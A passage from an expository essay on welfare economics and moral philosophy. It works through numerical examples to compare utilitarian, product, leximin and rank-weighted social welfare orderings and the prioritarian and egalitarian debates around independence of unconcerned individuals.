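Since g(1) is also 1 and g is increasing, 3m − 2m² = 1. The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and m is below 1, so m = 1/2. So g maps the midpoint of any two levels to the midpoint of their g values. By repeated halving and continuity, the graph of g is a straight line.

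The theorem's utilitarian conclusion is surprising because its invariance axiom allows us to compare both utility levels and utility differences between people. A planner can say that A is worse off than B and that B's loss is larger than A's gain, but not that A is badly off in absolute terms. Without a judgment of that kind, a continuous rule that satisfies the other axioms cannot give A's gains extra weight.

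### A separate zero for each person

If the zero of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, independence follows, because we can shift one person's utility level without changing anyone else's. Proofs that start from this assumption therefore don't need to assume independence as well.

They also don't require continuity or a third person. Subtracting 3 from B's utility in both (1, 7, c) and (4, 4, c) gives (1, 4, c) and (4, 1, c). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original vectors are equally good too.

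d'Aspremont and Gevers extend this idea to any number of people, with a method they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. Consider (1, 9, 5) and (4, 4, 7), which both add up to 15:

1. Sort both vectors, which anonymity allows: (1, 5, 9) and (4, 4, 7).
2. At each position, subtract the smaller number from both entries: (0, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 0).
3. Sort again: (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3).
4. Subtract again: (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

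The last two vectors are rearrangements of each other, so all the pairs in the list are ties. The same procedure reduces any two vectors with equal totals to a tie. If the totals differ, as with P = (1, 9, 5) and Q = (4, 4, 5), we take an equal amount from everyone in the vector with the larger total until the totals match. Taking 2/3 from each person in P gives a vector exactly as good as Q. Everyone is better off in P than in this reduced vector, so P is better than Q by the weak Pareto condition. Denicolò showed that the argument works even for rankings that need not be transitive, if we strengthen anonymity slightly.

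The proof is elegant, but it assumes an odd state of knowledge, in which we can compare A's gain with B's loss yet never say which of them is better off. Maskin calls this assumption somewhat arbitrary and presents his own theorem as a way to avoid it. The assumption is also fragile, because if we could establish just once that A and B were equally well off, we could work out their relative levels in every other outcome from their gains and losses.

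### A separate unit for each person

A similar argument gives the product rule. If we measure B's utility in units four times as large, the vectors (1, 16, c) and (4, 4, c), with positive utilities, become (1, 4, c) and (4, 1, c), which are again rearrangements of each other. So (1, 16, c) ties with (4, 4, c), as the product rule requires.

Multiplying a person's utility by a positive number adds a constant to its logarithm. Choosing a separate unit for each person's utility is therefore the same as choosing a separate zero for its logarithm, and every theorem about the sum becomes a theorem about the product. d'Aspremont and Gevers use this correspondence to show that a continuous ordering of positive utilities that satisfies strict Pareto, and stays the same when each person's unit is changed separately, must rank by a weighted product of utilities, and that anonymity makes the weights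 equal.

If the unit and zero of each person's utility were both arbitrary, anonymity would conflict with the Pareto principle, as in the relabelling example in the first section. The product therefore requires a zero that means the same thing for everybody.

In bargaining theory, the zero of each person's utility is what they get if there is no agreement. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, study how far selfish behaviour falls short of the best outcome for the group, and set each player's zero at their payoff when nobody receives any resources. In a two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the players' incentives unchanged but changes the ratio of the best total payoff to the equilibrium total from 3/2 to 13/8. If payoffs are multiplied instead of added, the ratio is 9/4 in both cases.

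The baseline also adds information that Milnor's argument lacks. If people's units are comparable but their zeros are not, the argument leaves only the sum. Shilov and colleagues point out that measuring gains from a common baseline allows a family of rules with different degrees of inequality aversion. But the ranking of P and Q then depends on a third outcome, which binary independence forbids.

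Using the baseline to measure fairness can have perverse effects. With baselines of 0, the product favours Q, which is better for A. If A's utility without an agreement is −10 instead, A's gains over the baseline are 11 in P and 14 in Q, while B's are still 9 and 4. The products for the two of them are then 99 and 56, so the rule favours P. A does worse because A would lose more if bargaining broke down. This may predict well how A and B would bargain, but it is a poor reason to think that P is better.

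### Ng's argument from noticeable differences

In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), Ng objects that derivations of utilitarianism like those of d'Aspremont and Gevers are "negative" because they restrict the available information until only one rule is left. Arrow's axioms also leave only dictatorship, but nobody concludes from this that dictatorship is desirable. Ng calls his own argument and John Harsanyi's argument from risk "positive" because their axioms support the sum directly.

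Ng starts from the fact that people can't perceive very small differences. Someone may be unable to tell 2 spoons of sugar from 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, but still prefer 2 to 1.8. Ng uses the smallest perceptible increase in happiness as a common unit of utility, so both the unit and differences in utility are comparable between people.

Ng later described the step from separability to an unweighted sum as resting on an "individualism-type axiom". A condition of this kind appears in his comparison of his work with a 2019 result by the economists Argenziano and Gilboa. Hold everyone else's utility exactly fixed. Society must then prefer a change if the remaining person perceives it as an improvement, and must be indifferent if that person perceives no difference. Ng concludes that social welfare rises by one unit whenever anyone's utility rises by one unit, whatever the levels. For an additive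 welfare function, this means

g(z + 1) = g(z) + 1 for every z.

So g is linear, except possibly within a single imperceptible step. In the running example, A gains three steps and B loses five, so P is better.

The condition is much stronger than it sounds. An advocate of the product rule agrees that society is better off whenever A or B perceives a gain and nobody else is affected. But under that rule, A's step from 1 to 2 adds about 0.69 to welfare, while B's step from 9 to 10 adds about 0.11. Ng gets equal steps by assuming that society also has a threshold of perception, and that one person's just perceptible gain always just reaches it. The limits of a person's senses explain why that person is indifferent between 2 spoons and 1.9, but not why a social ranking should have a threshold, let alone the same one for the destitute as for the comfortable.

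Ng's original axiom, weak majority preference, has the same difficulty. It requires society to prefer x to y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Suppose a change in a society of two moves A from 1 to 0.01 and B from 9 to 10.01, measured in perceptible steps. B perceives a gain and A perceives no loss, so the axiom requires society to approve. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off would reject the change because of A's fall. Argenziano and Gilboa raise a related worry about taking a cent from someone who won't notice. Ng replies that the axiom does not allow collecting a cent from everyone to make one person rich, because at least half must perceive a gain. He accepts the two-person transfer if it has no other bad effects.

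The unit is also open to dispute. Luce and Raiffa's objection to counting noticeable steps applies here too, since people with finer perception may not have more happiness at stake.

### Measurement or value judgement?

A ranking of lives should not depend on whether we write the same lives as (1, 9, c) or (11, 19, c + 10). Invariance axioms require more than this, because this condition alone doesn't rule out the product. A planner who adds 10 to every utility can subtract 10 again before multiplying, and will rank all lives as before. Similarly, forecasters who switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit write the freezing point of water as 32 instead of 0, but the temperature is the same.

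An invariance axiom forbids this adjustment by requiring the same formula on both scales. That requirement makes sense only if no level of utility has special significance. Maskin mentions Sen's suggestion that there may be a point below which misery dominates, and concedes that the axiom would then be too strong. Under the axiom, raising everyone from just below that point to far above it could never change how two distributions compare.

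Whether measurement alone justifies invariance to a common shift depends on whether there is a fact about where zero utility lies. d'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's point that our values may lead us to treat distinguishable situations alike, but can't lead us to treat indistinguishable situations differently. If there is no fact about where zero lies, nobody can give priority to people near it, and the invariance is unavoidable. If there is such a fact, ignoring it is an ethical decision that a believer in priority for the badly off has no reason to accept. A planner who merely doesn't know the fact, like Fleurbaey's utilitarian planner, has no reason to change principles.

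d'Aspremont and Gevers find that ethical intuition is of little help in judging invariance axioms directly, and propose to judge them by what they imply together with other axioms. On this test, someone who is confident that Q is better than P and accepts Maskin's other conditions should reject his invariance axiom. But that person then has to say what zero utility means, because a different answer could make P better.

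## Leximin: both axioms without continuity

The derivation of a sum relied on continuity. Without it, anonymity and independence also allow leximin, which compares positions one at a time from the worst-off upwards. Leximin is anonymous because it uses only sorted lists. It also satisfies independence in general, as it did in the running example wherever C came in those lists.

Moulin leaves the proof as an exercise. One way is to count the people at each utility level. Leximin prefers the outcome with fewer people at the lowest level where the counts differ. For (1, 2, 9) and (2, 4, 4), that level is 1, where the first has one person and the second has none, so leximin prefers the second.

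To check that this is the same rule, suppose the sorted lists of u and v first differ at position k, where u has the higher number. Let t be v's number at that position. Every number from position k on is at least t in both lists, so the counts are the same at all levels below t. At t, v has at least one more person than u. So t is the lowest level where the counts differ, and u has fewer people there.

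Deleting C, who has utility c in both outcomes, lowers both counts at level c by one. The difference between the counts stays the same at every level, so the ranking does too. We can then put C back at any other level, the same in both outcomes, without changing the ranking. Leximin therefore satisfies independence of unconcerned individuals, including the stronger version that lets us remove people.

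The same proof works for leximax, which prefers the outcome with more people at the highest level where the counts differ.

### Why no welfare function represents leximin

Leximin isn't continuous. In a society of two, for example, it ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 10) for every positive ε, but ranks (1, 2) below (1, 10).

No welfare function, continuous or not, can represent such an ordering. Suppose a function W did. For each number x between 0 and 1, (x, 3) is better than (x, 2), so there is a gap between W(x, 2) and W(x, 3). If y is greater than x, then (y, 2) is better than (x, 3), so the gap for y lies entirely above the gap for x. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so W can't exist. The same argument works in a larger society if we keep everyone else at 10.

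This proof requires a continuum of utility levels. If utilities are whole numbers, leximin is an additive rule, because for n people we can represent it by the sum of g(z) = −(n + 1)^(−z). With three people, one person at level 1 contributes −1/4, while three people at level 2 contribute only −3/16 in total, so the lower level always takes priority. However, g has to be steeper in a larger population.

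### Leximin, leximax or a sum

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers asked which rankings remain possible if we can compare utility levels but not differences. The ranking must then stay the same when we apply any one increasing transformation to everyone's utility. Suppose A is worse off than B in both outcomes, and A gains while B loses, as in a move from (1, 9, c) to (2, 8, c), where c is C's utility. A's and B's four utilities come in the same order in every conflict of this kind, so some increasing transformation turns any one conflict into any other. Independence lets us ignore C, so every such conflict must have the same result.

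That result can't be a tie. If (1, 9, c) tied with both (2, 8, c) and (3, 8, c), those two would also tie with each other, but strict Pareto ranks (3, 8, c) above (2, 8, c). So the ranking either always favours the worse-off person or always favours the better-off person, and with anonymity this leaves only leximin and leximax.

Independence is essential here. A rule that compares the middle position first also uses only levels, but it violates independence because it ranks Q = (4, 4, c) above P = (1, 9, c) when c is 0 and below P when c is 10.

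The paper ended by asking which rules remain if we can compare both levels and differences. Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, gave the answer. In the version that d’Aspremont and Gevers state in their later survey, there are more than two people and the ordering satisfies:

- strict Pareto;
- independence of unconcerned individuals;
- invariance to a common change of unit and zero;
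- the weak symmetry condition under which any two people have at least one conflict of interest that society regards as a tie.

The ordering must then be leximin, leximax or a rule that ranks outcomes by a weighted sum, with positive weights, whenever their sums differ. The theorem doesn't determine how the third kind of rule ranks outcomes with equal sums. Such a rule could treat them as equally good, or use leximin as a tie-breaker and rank (5, 5, c) above (1, 9, c).

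The survey omits the proof because of its length. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, gives an elementary proof that assumes full anonymity. This proof relies on a threshold that independence makes the same for all positions, and that can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

To see why, take two people at different levels and suppose we move both to a common level. This is an improvement if the common level is high enough and makes things worse if it is low enough. The threshold is some fraction m of the way from the lower level to the higher one. By invariance, m is the same for every pair of levels, and by independence, it doesn't depend on anyone else's level.

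Now take four people at 0, 1, 1 and 8. We can split them into two pairs, move each pair to its cut-off, and then combine the results in the same way until all four are at one level. There are two ways to form the pairs:

| m | 0 with 1, and 1 with 8 | 0 with 8, and 1 with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1, then 0 | 0 and 1, then 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 and 2.75, then 0.875 | 2 and 1, then 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 and 4.5, then 2.5 | 4 and 1, then 2.5 |
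| 1 | 1 and 8, then 8 | 8 and 1, then 8 |

Without continuity, the replacements may not be exact ties, but we can make the error as small as we like. If m were 1/4, the original list would be about as good as everyone having 0.875 and also about as good as everyone having 1.25, which contradicts strict Pareto. The same four-person example rules out every value of m except 0, 1/2 and 1, which give leximin, the sum and leximax respectively.

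### Narrowing the list

Further conditions shorten the theorem's list:

| Added condition | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Sums with unequal weights |
| Continuity | Leximin, leximax and sums with a tie-breaker |
| Minimal equity | Leximax |

Full anonymity and continuity together allow only the unweighted sum of utilities, as in Maskin's theorem. The 1977 paper uses an axiom called minimal equity to rule out leximax. The later survey restates this axiom as a condition on rankings, which requires at least one conflict between two people in which the worse-off person does not lose.

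Sakamoto proposes a stricter condition that at least one transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person, with the total fixed, must be a strict improvement. Sakamoto states that only leximin satisfies this condition together with full anonymity and the other axioms. This seems to be a mistake, because ranking by the sum, with leximin as a tie-breaker, also satisfies them all. It meets the stricter condition because it ranks (5, 5, c) above (1, 9, c).

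However, anyone who prefers Q to P, and accepts full anonymity and the theorem's other conditions, has to adopt leximin. The sum favours P, and so does leximax, because 9 is greater than 4. Anyone who adopts leximin must also prefer (1.1, 1.2, 1.2) to (1, 100, 100).

Few people who prefer Q would want to go that far. They can avoid it by rejecting the invariance axiom, as supporters of the product rule do, or by giving up independence. For example, a planner could compare the worst-off first and use the total to break ties. This rule violates independence because it ranks P above Q when C has 0 but Q above P when C has 10.

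### Leximin as a limit of additive rules

For positive utilities, the additive rules with g(z) = −z^(−q) approach leximin as q grows. The table shows their scores for the two lists above:

| q | (1, 100, 100) | (1.1, 1.2, 1.2) | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.02 | −2.58 | first |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.07 | first |
| 8 | −1.00 | −0.93 | second |

At q = 7, the two large gains still outweigh the worst-off person's loss of 0.1. At q = 8, they no longer do.

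The same thing happens with any two lists that leximin doesn't rank equally. Let t again be the lowest level at which the counts differ. The contributions of people below t cancel out. Someone at a higher level s contributes (t/s)^q times as much as someone at t, which shrinks to zero as q grows. Because there are finitely many people, the extra person at t outweighs everyone above t once q is large enough.

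But no single q gives the leximin ranking of every pair. If we replace the second list with (1.01, 1.02, 1.02), the ranking switches between q = 69 and q = 70, and for smaller gains it switches at a still larger q. Leximax is the corresponding limit of the sum of z^p as p grows.

### The price of absolute priority

Under leximin, the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any losses to people above, as long as none of them falls to the bottom. Moulin illustrates the possible loss in total utility with an office that shares a radio among five stations. Ninety-six people like one station, the other four each like a different one of the remaining stations, and everyone's utility is the share of time their favourite is on. Leximin gives each station 20% of the time, for a total utility of 20 instead of a possible 96. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives the popular station all the time,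 and maximizing the product gives it 96%.

Leximin looks absurd when the stations play music. But Moulin finds equal time much more sensible if each station broadcasts news from its listeners' home town and all the listeners are far from home. The case for strong priority therefore depends partly on whether utility measures a need or a taste.

Additive rules have the opposite problem. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

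Suppose that Jones has 10 if we rescue him and 1 if we wait, while each viewer has 100 if we interrupt the match and 101 if we don't. Under leximin, the rescue is better however many viewers there are. With g(z) = −1/z, waiting is better with more than 9,090 viewers. A steeper g raises this threshold but can't remove it, because each viewer's gain adds a fixed positive amount and Jones's loss is finite. With g(z) = −z^(−8), the threshold is about 130 quadrillion viewers, so in practice the rescue would always be better. But the same rule also ranks (1.1, 1.2, 1.2) above (1, 100, 100).

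### Looking for a middle way

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, ask whether the worst-off can have priority that is not absolute. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show how hard this is. They use replication invariance, which requires that if u is at least as good as v, then k copies of u are at least as good as k copies of v.

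Suppose we always approve of giving 1 unit to one of the worst-off people at a cost of 0.1 to each rich person, however many rich people there are. Take a population with one poor person and make 1,000 copies of it:

1. Give 1 unit to one of the 1,000 poor people, which costs every rich person 0.1.
2. Spread that unit evenly among the poor, as the Pigou-Dalton principle allows, so that each has gained 0.001.
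3. Repeat both steps 100 times. Each poor person has now gained 0.1, and each rich person has lost 10.

We can remove the copies by replication invariance. In the original population, a gain of 0.1 for the poor person therefore justifies a loss of 10 for everyone else, provided they are still rich afterwards. With more copies, we can make the loss as large as we like relative to the gain, so protecting the worst-off from many small claims leads to giving them absolute priority.

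In the 2023 paper, which he revised in 2025, Sakamoto shows that one natural compromise fails even without replication invariance. Suppose we approve of two kinds of change. One gives 5 to a poor person and takes 1 from every rich person. The other takes 1 from a poor person and gives 5 to each of three rich people. Start with 6 poor people and 108 rich people:

| Changes | Each poor person | Each rich person |
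|---|---|---|
| The first kind, once for each poor person | +5 | −6 |
| The second kind, six times for each poor person, with different rich people each time | −6 | +5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

We have approved every step, yet everyone is worse off.

Sakamoto's solution is to count the beneficiaries as a share of the population instead of as a fixed number. Large gains to a large enough share of people can then outweigh a small loss to one person. His proposed rule gives up replication invariance. It adds two terms:

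w × (the sum of u − θ for everyone below a threshold θ) + (1 − w) × (average utility).

The weight w may depend on the size of the population. With w = 0.2 and θ = 10, leaving Jones at 1 lowers the first term by 1.8. If each viewer gains 1 from the match, the second term rises by less than 0.8 however many viewers there are, so we should rescue Jones.

For a fixed population, this rule is additive, with a g that is steeper below the threshold than above it. It therefore satisfies anonymity, independence, strict Pareto and continuity. But g changes with the number of people, so the rule violates the version of independence that lets us remove unconcerned individuals. With w = 0.2 and θ = 4, Q is better than P when C is present, whatever C's utility. If we remove C and keep the same weight, P is better, 3.4 to 3.2. So a planner who uses this rule still has to decide whether C belongs to society.

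The rule also permits grave sacrifices when the others gain enough. Sakamoto compares a country in which one person has −100 and everyone else has 200 with one in which that person has 0 and everyone else has 100. With w = 0.2 and θ = 0, the first scores about 140 and the second about 80. He suggests replacing utility in the second term with a function with an upper limit, but concedes that large gains to people already well off would then count for almost nothing.

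## Does concern for inequality conflict with independence?

An additive rule with a concave g favours equality by giving gains more weight at low levels of utility. Someone who objects to inequality itself may think this misses the point. What troubles them is that A has 1 while B has 9, and not only that A has 1. Their case against independence of unconcerned individuals runs as follows:

1. More inequality makes an outcome worse, other things being equal.
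2. Inequality is a relation between people, so the amount of it depends on everyone's utility, including C's.
3. The same change for A and B can therefore reduce inequality by different amounts, depending on where C stands.
4. A large reduction may justify a loss of total utility that a small one wouldn't. So the ranking of two outcomes can depend on someone who has the same utility in both, and independence is false.

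To put numbers on this, we can measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people in P = (1, 9, c) and Q = (4, 4, c):

| c | Gaps in P | Gaps in Q | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 10 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Moving from P to Q always lowers total utility by 2 units. Suppose a planner scores outcomes by total utility minus a quarter of the sum of the gaps. The reduction in inequality then adds 2.5 units to the score when C has 0 but only 1.5 when C has 10, so Q is better when C has 0 and P is better when C has 10.

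This is equivalent to the rank-dependent sum with weights 3, 2 and 1. With three people, the gaps add up to twice the distance from the worst-off to the best-off. Subtracting a quarter of them from the total changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which are half of 3, 2 and 1. An egalitarian of this kind would consider the reversal that counted against the rule earlier to be correct.

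The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) discusses a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version the inhabitants are much better off than people on other planets, and in another they are much worse off. Their level of well-being and the benefit to them are the same in both versions. Temkin thinks the travellers should accept a larger personal sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else. Independence rules this out, because people on the other planets neither gain nor lose.

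One reply is that the travellers in the first version have reason to regret that they can't send the asteroid to a planet where people are poorer. That may explain why the two versions feel different. But Temkin's claim is about how much the travellers should give up, and regret about an option they don't have doesn't change that amount. A defender of independence therefore has to deny the claim.

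### Priority without comparison

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) offered a way to favour the worse-off without assuming that inequality is bad. He began with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who has one healthy child and one seriously ill child, and must choose between living in the city and living in a suburb. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child 20 and the ill child 10, and the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. The parent might still choose the city, either because it narrows the gap between the children or because, in Parfit's words, "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are". Philosophers now call the second view prioritarianism.

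With these numbers, the parent needs a strong form of it to favour the city. Summing square roots or logarithms still ranks the suburb higher (for logarithms, this follows from comparing the products, 225 for the suburb and 200 for the city). Summing −1/z ranks the city higher, but only just, with −0.150 against −0.151 for the suburb.

Parfit explained the difference between the two reasons with an analogy. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On the prioritarian view, a benefit to A likewise matters more because A is at 1, and it would matter just as much if B didn't exist. The value of a benefit depends only on the recipient's own level, so C's level can't affect how A's gain compares with B's loss. Prioritarianism therefore satisfies independence.

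Parfit gave no formula for prioritarianism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum of a strictly concave function g of each person's well-being. These are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, strict Pareto, continuity, independence and the strict Pigou-Dalton principle, under which every Pigou-Dalton transfer is an improvement.

The philosopher John Broome uses independence to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism. On his account, both give value to equality, but a prioritarian's welfare function is a sum across people and an egalitarian's isn't. He also describes two risky alternatives that the views must rank differently. His definition is precise, but it makes egalitarianism conflict with independence by stipulation. It can't show that everyone who cares about inequality must be an egalitarian in Broome's sense.

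Broome also doubts that prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. If we take the square root of every utility, (1, 9) becomes (1, 3) and (4, 4) becomes (2, 2). Adding up the new numbers is utilitarianism on a different scale. The usual reply is that the two scales differ in how much well-being people gain or lose. In a move from P to Q, B loses 5 and A gains 3 on the old scale, but on the new one the loss and the gain are both 1. Prioritarians must be able to say that B loses more than A gains, but that the two changes matter equally. This requires a measure of well-being that doesn't already include moral weights, and someone without one can't tell whether they are a prioritarian or a utilitarian.

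Parfit thought prioritarianism also avoids an objection to egalitarianism. Suppose B falls from 9 to 1. The inequality between A and B disappears, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must consider this an improvement in one way, even though nobody gains. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. It applies both to moderate egalitarians, who accept that the change is worse overall, and to strong ones, who sometimes think such a change is better overall. Under the rule that subtracts gaps, a planner is moderate if they subtract less than half of each gap and strong if they subtract more. A strong planner ranks (1, 1, 1) above (1, 1, 2), which violates strict Pareto.

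Temkin replies that the objection relies on the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He rejects this principle because of cases in which our choices determine who will exist. If a woman conceives now, her child will have a life barely worth living, and if she waits, she will have a different child with a happy life. Conceiving now seems worse, but it isn't worse for the child she would have, who would otherwise never exist. Prioritarians can give up the principle and still find levelling down hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether (1, 1, 5, 5) is better in any respect than (3, 7, 10, 15), in which the worst-off have much more.

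Whoever is right, the levelling-down objection is a poor argument for independence. It challenges the premise that inequality is bad in itself, but one can defend a rule that violates independence without that premise. For example, the philosopher Lara Buchak supports rank-dependent weights by asking what a cautious person would choose without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Her argument does not imply that B's fall is good in any way.

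### Inequality inside an additive rule

Fleurbaey's reply to the egalitarian is that one can value equality and still accept independence. Suppose g is the square root, which makes P and Q equally good. The representative utility of A and B in P is then 4, while their mean utility is 5, and

4 = 5 × (1 − 0.2).

The 0.2 is an index of inequality that goes back to Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, where it applied to incomes. In general,

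inequality = 1 − (representative utility ÷ mean utility).

The index is the share of total utility that society could give up without loss of welfare if the rest were shared equally. A and B have 10 units between them, and 8 units shared equally would be just as good, so the index is 0.2. A steeper g gives a higher index for the same pair, such as 0.4 for the logarithm and 0.64 for −1/z. The index is always zero for the plain sum.

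So a planner who ranks by the sum of square roots also ranks by mean utility times one minus inequality. That sounds like an egalitarian rule, and C's utility affects how unequal the society is:

| Outcome | Mean | Inequality | Mean × (1 − inequality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with c = 0 | 3.33 | 0.467 | 1.78 |
| Q with c = 0 | 2.67 | 0.333 | 1.78 |
| P with c = 9 | 6.33 | 0.140 | 5.44 |
| Q with c = 9 | 5.67 | 0.039 | 5.44 |

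The move from P to Q lowers the index by 0.133 when C has 0 and by 0.101 when C has 9. The mean falls by 0.67 in both cases, and P and Q tie whatever C has. Inequality lowers welfare here, and both inequality and the amount by which the move reduces it depend on C. But independence still holds, so the last step of the egalitarian's argument doesn't follow from the others. C's level also affects how much a fall in the mean lowers welfare and how much a fall in the index raises it, and the effects cancel.

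According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Decomposition Theorem, any welfarist ranking that satisfies continuity and the strict Pigou-Dalton principle can be written as total utility minus some measure of inequality. So we can't use independence as a test of whether someone values equality.

The theorem does not determine why a planner ranks outcomes in a particular way. One planner may use the square root as g because they consider a benefit to A, whose utility is 1, more urgent than a benefit to B, whose utility is 9. Another may reach the same ranking because they want a high mean and a low Atkinson index. If B's utility falls from 9 to 1, both planners agree that the representative utility of A and B falls from 4 to 1. The second planner also counts the fall in the index from 0.2 to 0 as an improvement, and so has to answer the Levelling Down Objection. The first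 planner can derive the same index from g but does not treat a lower index as an improvement in itself.

An egalitarian could also complain that the index was bound to fit, because Atkinson's method constructs it from g. This seems right. The Decomposition Theorem covers the rank-dependent sum as well as the additive rules, so the fact that a rule can be written with an inequality term is weak evidence that the term measures what egalitarians object to. The sum of gaps is at least as plausible a measure, and a planner who subtracts a quarter of that sum violates independence. The egalitarian's objection can therefore succeed, but only with a further premise about how to measure inequality and weigh it against the total.

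The choice of measure often makes no difference to the ranking. Atkinson compared distributions with the same mean by their Lorenz curves, which show how much the worst-off person has, then the worst-off two together, and so on. If one distribution's curve is never below the other's, every concave g ranks that distribution at least as high, and so does every rank-dependent sum whose weights never increase towards the top. For example, the running totals are 3, 8 and 15 for (3, 5, 7) and 1, 8 and 15 for (1, 7, 7), so all these rules rank (3, 5, 7) at least as high.

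When the curves cross, the rules can rank the distributions differently. The running totals are 2, 5 and 15 for (2, 3, 10) and 1, 8 and 15 for (1, 7, 7), so the first curve starts above the second and then falls below it. The product rule ranks (2, 3, 10) higher, by 60 to 49, but the rank-dependent sum ranks (1, 7, 7) higher, by 24 to 22.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, because it weighs one person's loss against another's gain as if a single person were accepting a loss now for a gain later. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that prioritarianism fails in much the same way, although it seems to do better because prioritarians care who receives a benefit. The paper develops a critique that Otsuka first made with Alex Voorhoeve.

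The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the charge with two cases. Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and she needs treatment before anyone knows which:

| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight |
|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 |

Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. But a planner who maximizes the expected sum of the square roots of well-being scores the treatments 2.32 and 2.29, and so gives her the first, which is for the severe impairment.

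In the other case nothing is uncertain. Bernard has the severe impairment, Chimwala has the slight one, and only one of them can be treated. The outcomes are (4, 7) if Bernard is treated and (2, 10) if Chimwala is. The square roots add up to 4.65 and 4.58, exactly twice Anandi's scores, so the planner treats Bernard.

Otsuka complains that the planner ignores a good justification for giving Anandi the other treatment, which is that it is the better bet for her. Otsuka also complains that the planner disregards the fact that Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims, whereas Anandi is competing with nobody.

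Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that prioritarians respect the separateness of persons where there are separate persons. They don't think a larger gain for Chimwala is enough to justify a loss for Bernard, who is worse off. Anandi's case involves only one person, so there is no separateness to neglect. At most, prioritarians neglect what Porter calls the unity of the individual, because the same person faces both the risk and the chance of a gain.

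Porter also questions whether that is a mistake. Suppose Emma deserves ten years in prison for killing someone. We could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. This is a better bet for her, but people who believe in deserved punishment won't accept that as a reason to offer it. Similarly, someone who thinks justice protects people from bad outcomes may not accept Anandi's better bet as a reason to risk leaving her at 2.

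The analogy is weaker than it looks because punishment, unlike Anandi's treatment, isn't usually meant to benefit the person who receives it. Porter anticipates this objection and replies that on some theories, such as Hegel's, punishment honours the criminal and so is good for them, but few readers will find this reply sufficient. Porter ultimately relies on the claim that our intuitions about Anandi are not decisive. That is fair, but it isn't a reason to treat her against her expected interest.

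Prioritarians can also apply their weights only to conflicts between people, and maximize Anandi's expected well-being when nobody else is affected. The additive rule for utility vectors allows this because it ranks outcomes but doesn't determine how to rank risks. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) returned to the moral difference between affecting one person and affecting several, and considered whether we need egalitarian principles as well as prioritarian ones.

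*Competing Claims and Separate Persons* (2012), a response to Otsuka's article, instead takes respect for separate persons to mean valuing each person for their own sake, and not as a means to a large total. On this view, such respect affects what we should want and regret, but not which actions are right. If this is what separateness requires, no ranking of utility vectors can satisfy or violate it.

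Otsuka's complaint compares a one-person case with a two-person case, while independence concerns third parties whose utilities stay the same. We can agree that Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims and still think, as Adler does, that the strength of each claim depends only on the claimant's own utilities. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve prefer egalitarian views, which they think better respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons.

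But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* that egalitarians who care only about inequality in outcomes can't explain why Anandi's case should differ from Bernard and Chimwala's. To explain it, egalitarians must also object to unfair inequalities in expected utility, or let inequalities determine the strength of competing claims. So giving up independence for utility vectors would not by itself answer Otsuka.

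### Weights that depend on rank

Anyone who gives up independence needs another way to limit the possible rules. The main proposal keeps independence only when everyone's position stays the same. If two utility vectors, each sorted from worst-off to best-off, have the same number at some position, then replacing it with another number in both must not affect how the vectors compare, provided both remain in order. For example, (1, 5, 9) and (2, 5, 7) both have 5 in the middle, and replacing it with 3 or 6 must not affect the comparison. The condition does not cover replacing it with 10, because the person in the middle would then be the best-off.

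Ebert (1988), in *Measurement of inequality*, introduced this restricted axiom. In the version that d’Aspremont and Gevers give, the social welfare ordering satisfies:

- strict Pareto, anonymity and continuity;
- invariance to a common change of unit and zero;
- independence among vectors whose entries run in order of size.

The ordering must then rank outcomes by a rank-dependent sum with positive weights:

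w1 × (lowest utility) + w2 × (second lowest) + ... + wn × (highest).

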